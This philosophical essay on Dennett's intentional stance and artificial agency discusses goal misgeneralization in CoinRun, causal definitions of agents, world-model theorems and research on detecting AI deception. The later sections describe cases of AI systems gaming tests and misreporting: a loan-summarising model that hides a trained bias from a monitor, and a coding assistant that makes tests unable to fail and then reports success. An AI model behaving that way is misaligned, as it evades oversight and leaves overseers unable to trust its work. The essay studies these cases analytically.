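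### What "impoverished" means

The objection that Dennett leaves agency impoverished could mean at least three things. One is that his account is false, because some things pass his test without being agents. The robot is an example for anyone who accepts Block's verdict on it. Language models with tools would be another for anyone who agrees with Barandiaran and colleagues, if the models became predictable enough to pass. But Dennett's defenders reject the judgements on which both examples depend.

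The objectors might instead mean that the account is incomplete, because it picks out the right things but doesn't explain what makes them agents. Whether that would make Dennett wrong depends on what he is claiming. The policy claim and the evidence claim can both be correct even if the account is incomplete. But the constitution claim, which he made in 1981, is about what agency consists in, so it is wrong if it leaves part of that out.

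Finally, the account might be adequate only for minimal agency. Dung defends a version of this view in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, which describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. He uses Dennett's criterion to define the simplest form of goal-directedness, which bacteria and chess programs share, but says that agency involves much more. The other dimensions can vary independently of goal-directedness and of one another. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, may plan for years ahead and reflect on her reasons, but she can do almost nothing without help. A chatbot without tools also depends on other people to act on what it writes, but Dung thinks it resembles her only in that respect.

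This third reading is the easiest to defend, because it does not depend on anyone's verdict about Block's robot. It also fits the pattern of disagreement between the rival accounts, which all include adult humans and differ mostly over simple creatures and machines. But it isn't neutral, because Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that a chess program has even minimal agency, as it has no norms of its own, and Steward would deny that bacteria have it. Dung can reply that they are using the word for something more demanding, in which case the dispute about minimal agency is partly about words.

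O'Brien describes a hungry cat that is stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog, takes fright and retreats. She also describes a hungry child who reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, and leaves it because it belongs to the friend and taking it would be wrong. An observer could predict from their wants and fears that neither will get what it was after. O'Brien counts both as intentional agents, but only the child recognises that she has more than one option, treats a fact as a reason and makes a decision. This difference will probably appear in later behaviour, for example when the child explains herself, but her action was different from the cat's whether or not anyone asks her about it.

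## What interventions and a look inside can show

If agents have causal powers that the intentional stance leaves out, we need a way to find out which things have them. Watching a system in its usual surroundings is often not enough, because different causes could produce the same behaviour there. But an observer can also change something and see how the system responds, or look inside it.

An online exchange about the intentional stance shows why even someone who cares only about prediction should want to do this. People who fear that a future AI system might do something no system has done before, such as cause human extinction, usually say that the system will be an agent with the wrong goal. One participant objected that this explains nothing if "agent" only means something we can predict by treating it as rational. We may have predicted the system well so far, but only in situations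 that didn't involve human extinction. Unless we know why those predictions worked, we have no reason to expect them to work in a situation that does.

Another participant replied that we can also require our description of the system to hold in new situations. To build one that does, we would want to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, so we would need assumptions about how the system works inside. This participant thought these assumptions would add to Dennett's account of what an agent is without replacing it. The first participant agreed.

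A thermostat shows how much we need to know about causes. Someone who says her thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees will be surprised if she puts a steaming kettle under it and the heating goes off in a cold room. She could say afterwards that the thermostat falsely believed the room was warm. But to predict this, she would have to know that it responds only to the air around it, though not which two metals are in its strip. So a description has to match only the causes that make a difference in the new situation.

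### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs to play the game using reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The only reward was ten points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and the programs learnt to reach it reliably.

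At this stage, an observer could have predicted the program's behaviour equally well by assuming that it wanted the coin or that it wanted to reach the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

Bayes' rule shows why watching for longer would not have helped. An observer who is comparing the two goals should calculate:

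P(coin | behaviour) / P(end | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | coin) / P(behaviour | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)]

While the coin is at the end, both goals make the program's behaviour equally likely, so the fraction in the first square brackets is 1 and the observer's odds don't change, even after 100,000 levels. If she moves the coin, a program whose goal is the coin might miss it in 5% of levels, while one whose goal is the end might miss it in only 45%, because it will often run into the coin by accident. Each miss then multiplies the odds in favour of the end by nine, so two misses multiply them by 81.

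Accidents of this kind are common. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline program got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the trained program might have done slightly better because it had learnt to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck, rather than because it was seeking coins. They also saw it move past the coin.

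Training on more varied levels greatly reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, programs were much more likely to go to it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The resulting program could find coins anywhere.

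None of this refutes Dennett. He required predictions to succeed reliably over a large body of behaviour, and predictions based on "it wants the coin" failed as soon as the coin moved. The researchers also discovered this failure from behaviour alone. But the experiments count against inferring a system's goal from a long run of successes in similar circumstances.

An observer can also be right that a system is an agent but wrong about its goal. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' Bayesian test to paths through a small simulated maze. The test gave a 99.99% probability that a program was an agent both when it reached its goal and when it went efficiently to where the goal used to be. For a program that got stuck when it started from a new position, the probability was less than 7%.

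### Through the wall

The coin experiment did not show whether the program was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time.

The researchers also looked inside the program, which they trained using two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training adjusts the actor to choose moves that the critic rates highly. The researchers compared the critic's estimates with and without a coin in view, using 950 images from different stages of the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the program passed through it.

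The critic's estimates affect the actor only during training. In the finished program they predict reward without choosing moves, much as a barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Someone who had read only these estimates would have concluded that the program wanted to be next to the wall, and would have mistakenly expected it to stop there or come back. To learn about a system's powers by looking inside it, we have to find the parts that produce its behaviour, and a part that looks like a record of its desires may not be one of them.

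### What the system would do if the world were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes intervention part of the definition of agency. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A profit-seeking firm would set different prices if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

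In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. An experimenter can change how slippery the ice is, where the cheese usually is, or both:

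| How often the mouse ends up where it chose | How often the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

Suppose one mouse learns from experience and another always chooses right. At first they behave identically. If the experimenter moves the cheese, the learner will start choosing left after enough trials, while the other mouse will keep choosing right and get the cheese only 30% of the time. The same will happen if she makes the ice so slippery that a mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, only the learner is an agent. But if the experimenter makes both changes at once, the learner will keep choosing right too, because right is again the better choice.

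The same method can distinguish what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. Suppose the experimenter starts handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse cared about its position only because of the cheese, it will stop adapting to changes in the ice, but if it likes the right-hand square for itself, it will still adapt. This experiment can therefore show whether a mouse goes somewhere in order to eat, which MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness could not.

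One of Langosco and colleagues' programs seems to have turned a means into an end. It got rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

### Who adapts?

Adding interventions to the definition changes which things count as agents. If an engineer replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

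The same verdict applies to the CoinRun program. It stopped learning when its training ended, so the training process counts as an agent but the finished player does not. This is a strange conclusion, because the finished player can cross levels it has never seen. Kenton and colleagues accept the result, and think it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

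Some systems that have finished training can still meet their definition. Suppose a language model is about to use a command to copy some files, and then reads that the command now deletes them. If it chooses another command, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions, even though its network has not changed. They count people as agents for a similar reason, since we usually change what we do when somebody tells us our actions will have different consequences.

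Kenton and colleagues say that the definition can be read as an elaboration of Dennett's intentional stance. It is stricter than a test that considers only what a system has actually done, but it is still a test of behaviour. Block's robot, which looks up its movements in a table, would pass. The table has an entry for every history of sights and sounds, including those in which the fridge door starts to open on the other side. After a few failed attempts, the robot would pull the other edge, as a person would. Because the table covers every possible intervention on the surroundings, such interventions cannot expose the robot as they can expose a mouse that always turns right.

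As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves the cheese out of her model and records only where the mouse goes, the method will treat the mouse's position as its ultimate goal. They also show that programs like the CoinRun player can look like one agent or two during training. A detailed model contains an actor that tries to do what the critic rates highly and a critic that tries to estimate rewards correctly, while a coarser model contains a single agent that tries to get rewards. These descriptions are compatible, so deciding how many agents there really are requires another method.

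The proof that the method finds the right agents also rests on strong assumptions. For instance, every agent must make the best possible choice after every intervention. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she likes, which is impossible with a real mouse. And if a person and a robot share a goal, the method wrongly counts them as a single agent.

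### What it takes to cope with every change

Coping with changes may require knowledge of what causes what. Suppose a program has to decide whether to bring in the washing, and it has readings from a barometer but no view of the sky. As long as nobody interferes with the barometer, the program can do well by relying on the correlation between a low needle and rain. Now suppose a child pushes the needle down. Even if the program is told about this, it will decide sensibly only if it treats the needle as a sign of rain and not as a cause.

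Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a general version of this claim. They measure how well a system decides by its regret:

regret = expected score of the best policy − expected score of the system's policy

Richens and Everitt then consider a large set of changes to the system's surroundings, including every way of choosing among those changes at random. Each change alters a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing the needle at "low" or moving it up by five points. They show that if a system has zero regret after all of these changes, someone who knows its policies can work out the causal structure of everything in its surroundings that affects its score, including the exact probabilities. If the regret is small, that person can work out an approximate version, in which the errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret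 and some weak causal links may be missing.

A made-up example shows how she could do this. The program gets one point if it brings the washing in and it rains, or leaves it out and it stays dry. Otherwise it gets nothing. The outsider wants to find r, the probability of rain when the air pressure is low. She hides the barometer and tells the program about a lottery: with probability m she will make the pressure low, and with probability 1 − m she will prevent rain altogether. The chance of rain is now m × r, so the program should bring in the washing if m × r is more than 1/2. She tries different values of m and finds that the program changes its decision at 0.625. So:

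r = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8

An imperfect program may change its decision slightly too early or too late. A wrong decision loses it |2mr − 1| points on average, which is very little near the correct switching point. If its regret is never more than 0.05 and r is really 0.8, the outsider's estimate of r will be between 0.76 and 0.84.

The theorem has several conditions. The system's decisions must not change the part of the world that determines its score, which is true of bringing in washing but not of running through a level in CoinRun. The best decision must depend on the state of the world, or the system would have nothing to adapt to. The outsider must know how the system's decisions are scored, and the variables must include every common cause. Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" tasks and can fail in finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how widely the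 outcomes vary without changing their average.

A follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers systems whose actions do change the world. Such a system can fully observe its surroundings and receives one goal after another, such as bringing those surroundings into a certain state. The paper proves that if the system achieves many of these goals nearly as often as the best possible policy would, an outsider can work out from its choices how its surroundings respond to each action.

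According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the error in the earlier result shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require. Quadrupling the required planning would therefore halve the error. The paper extends the result to systems that cannot see everything and whose behaviour involves chance, and shows that less capable systems also contain enough information for an outsider to compute a model.

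These theorems support Dennett's claim that versatile behaviour constrains a system's inner workings. If a system copes with enough changes, its behaviour must be related to the causal structure of its surroundings. But saying that the system "contains" a model in this sense means only that somebody could work out the model from its policy. Running the washing lottery on a huge table of correct decisions would also show that r is 0.8, though no part of the table represents the chance of rain and the table does no reasoning about the weather. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people also use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things, so it is easy to read more into the theorems than they prove.

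They also concern the program's need to understand what causes rain, whereas the objection to prediction-based accounts is about whether the people who predict the program understand what causes its decisions.

The follow-up theorem also requires the outsider to know which goal the system is pursuing at each moment. She can easily know this if she chose the goals herself, but not if she is watching an animal such as a cat. Without this knowledge she can learn little, because McGregor and colleagues' theorem showed that every deterministic policy is the best one for some combination of goal and beliefs.

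### What a finite number of tests leaves open

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the system does well after every change in an infinite set. Real experimenters can make only a few changes, and a system that passes all their tests may still be pursuing a different goal from the one they infer. A program that found the coin in a thousand random places might be pursuing coins, round yellow things, or anything that isn't part of the scenery. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a program learnt to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its earlier behaviour had not shown whether colour or shape mattered more.

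Researchers also have to think of the right test. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable because they had noticed that "go to the wall" would explain the program's behaviour just as well as "move right". They acknowledged that there might be other explanations.

Knowing how a system works lets us predict its behaviour in some cases we haven't tested. An engineer who knows that a thermostat uses a metal strip that bends as it warms does not have to test it at every temperature or near every source of heat. Similarly, if we knew which features of the screen made the CoinRun program move right, we could predict what it would do in many levels that nobody had built.

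Even infinitely many behavioural tests could not reveal how Block's robot works. Someone who believes that agency depends on how a system produces its movements will want to look inside, however well the system has behaved.

### Reflexes and plans

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses how hard it is to tell which of a system's behaviours come from beliefs and goals. The three Google DeepMind researchers want to detect strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give people false beliefs in order to achieve something. To check whether a detector works, they need examples that are definitely deceptive and examples that are definitely honest.

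One of their comparisons is with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learnt that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in exactly the same way, it has probably learnt a simple response and is not thinking about what its owner believes.

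Smith and colleagues describe a language model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to grant the loans. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learnt to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or it might only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training task was so narrow, but that only further investigation could settle the matter.

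### Why language models are harder than animals

Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's account of belief, on which we can often infer what a creature believes from what it wants and what it does. They argue that this method works less well on language models than on animals, for three reasons.

The beliefs we ascribe to a language model are much less stable. A few words in its instructions can change what it seems to believe, and it readily responds to a description of a situation by playing a part. Suppose an experimenter tells a model that nobody will check its work, and it starts to cut corners. It may now believe that nobody is watching, or it may be playing a lazy worker in a story. This is a serious problem for the kind of experiment that Kenton and colleagues recommend, because the experimenter has to know that she has changed the model's beliefs about the world and not just the part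 it is playing.

We also know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A biologist can assume that most animals want to eat, escape predators, fight off rivals and mate, and Dennett relied on a similar list to explain how to work out a creature's desires. We have no such list for language models. Saying that a model wants to do well on the measure its training optimised is, according to Smith and colleagues, like saying that animals want to leave as many descendants as possible. Evolution selected animals for this, but few of them have it as a goal, just as the CoinRun program did not pursue the coin that its training rewarded.

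A model that only converses produces only text. If a man says he has no money and then pays for a round of drinks, his action shows what he really believed. If a model contradicts an earlier statement, we have two pieces of text and no obvious reason to treat either as the truth about its beliefs. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act through tools, such as coding assistants. If an assistant edits a file so that the tests cannot fail and then reports that they all passed, we can compare its action with its words.

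These difficulties are mostly practical, and Dennett could take them as reasons to ascribe fewer beliefs to language models. If a model's behaviour does not fit any stable set of beliefs and desires, on his account it does not fully have any. But the difficulties also show that someone can accept his account of belief and still be unable to say what a particular system believes.

### What a probe can find

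Researchers can look for beliefs inside a language model by training a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity and classifies it. For instance, they might give it many true and false statements and see whether it learns to tell them apart. If it does, the network contains the information, but the model may not use it, just as the CoinRun critic's estimates made no difference to the finished player's moves. To find out, researchers can change the part of the model's activity that carries the information and see whether its answers change.

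A probe can also miss a pattern that is real. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could use this pattern to predict its play. But the program may find these moves by searching possible continuations, without any part that represents a discovered attack. The lack of such a part would not show that the pattern was unreal, which supports Dennett against Fodor.

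Smith and colleagues also consider a version of Block's machine, a giant table that stores a language model's answers. Some of the answers might look like strategic deception, but a probe trained on some of the table's entries could not detect lies in others, because the entries have nothing in common inside the machine. An observer who already knew the truth could still catch the lies. So looking inside would show her that the machine was only a table, but would not help her work out what it "believed".

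### Wong's two approaches

Wong (2025) argues in *Interrogating artificial agency* that we need to study behaviour and inner workings together to decide whether an AI system is an agent. Someone who takes what he calls the architectural approach works like a physiologist, starting with things that are clearly agents, finding out how they are organised, and asking which parts of this organisation agency requires. Someone who takes the behavioural approach is more like a field biologist who has found an unknown species and has to judge it by what it does. Wong counts Burge and Barandiaran and colleagues as supporters of the architectural approach, and Turing and Dennett as supporters of the behavioural one.

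Wong thinks each approach has its own weakness. The physiologist may be too attached to the organisation she already knows, and refuse to recognise an agent that has nothing like a central nervous system. The field biologist may see agents everywhere, as Heider and Simmel's students did. Dennett can reduce this danger by demanding more from the predictions, but Wong thinks a deeper problem would remain. If we discovered that nothing in a system's organisation could plausibly support agency, we would surely stop calling it an agent, even if it had passed the strictest behavioural tests.

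This is true in some cases. If someone opened a chess-playing machine and found a small woman moving the pieces, nobody would still say that the machine wanted to win. But Wong's claim is more general, and is very close to step 4 of the objection. Cameron knows that Block's machine contains only a table, and she still accepts that it thinks. Wong's "surely" will persuade people who already agree with Block, but it gives Cameron no new reason to agree with him.

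His argument is stronger as advice about evidence. Suppose an observer is deciding whether a whining dog is deceiving its owner. If she has seen it change its tactics when the owner looks sceptical, and a study of its brain shows that it keeps track of what people can see, each finding makes the other more convincing. Someone who thinks that to be an agent is just to be predictable as one can still accept this, because facts about the brain help to predict what the dog will do in untested situations.

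Wong applied the two approaches to ChatGPT. He noted that it converses almost as well as a person, and asked why many researchers still doubted that it was an agent. Part of his answer was that language models did poorly on tests such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In people, general abilities depend on more specific ones, so someone who can discuss any subject can usually also solve simple puzzles. Because ChatGPT could converse but could not solve such puzzles, Wong thought it was unclear what abilities its conversation depended on.

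Newer models do much better on the original ARC puzzles, so this part of his argument is out of date. Anyone who cited failure on such tests as a reason to doubt that language models were agents now has to drop that reason or find another test.

But Wong also gave a reason that does not depend on any score. He pointed out that researchers know how they trained these models but do not understand how the trained networks produce their answers. A high score on puzzles is further evidence about behaviour. It reduces the likelihood that the models converse fluently without being able to reason, but it does not show how a model finds the rule in each puzzle or whether it wants to find it.

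Wong suggests that ChatGPT's training may count in favour of agency. It was trained partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a system sensitive to how far its outputs lead to reward, so perhaps it has goals of its own in some sense. The CoinRun programs are a reason for caution. Langosco and colleagues designed the training and rewarded only reaching the coin, yet they had to move the coin to find out that the program was not pursuing it.
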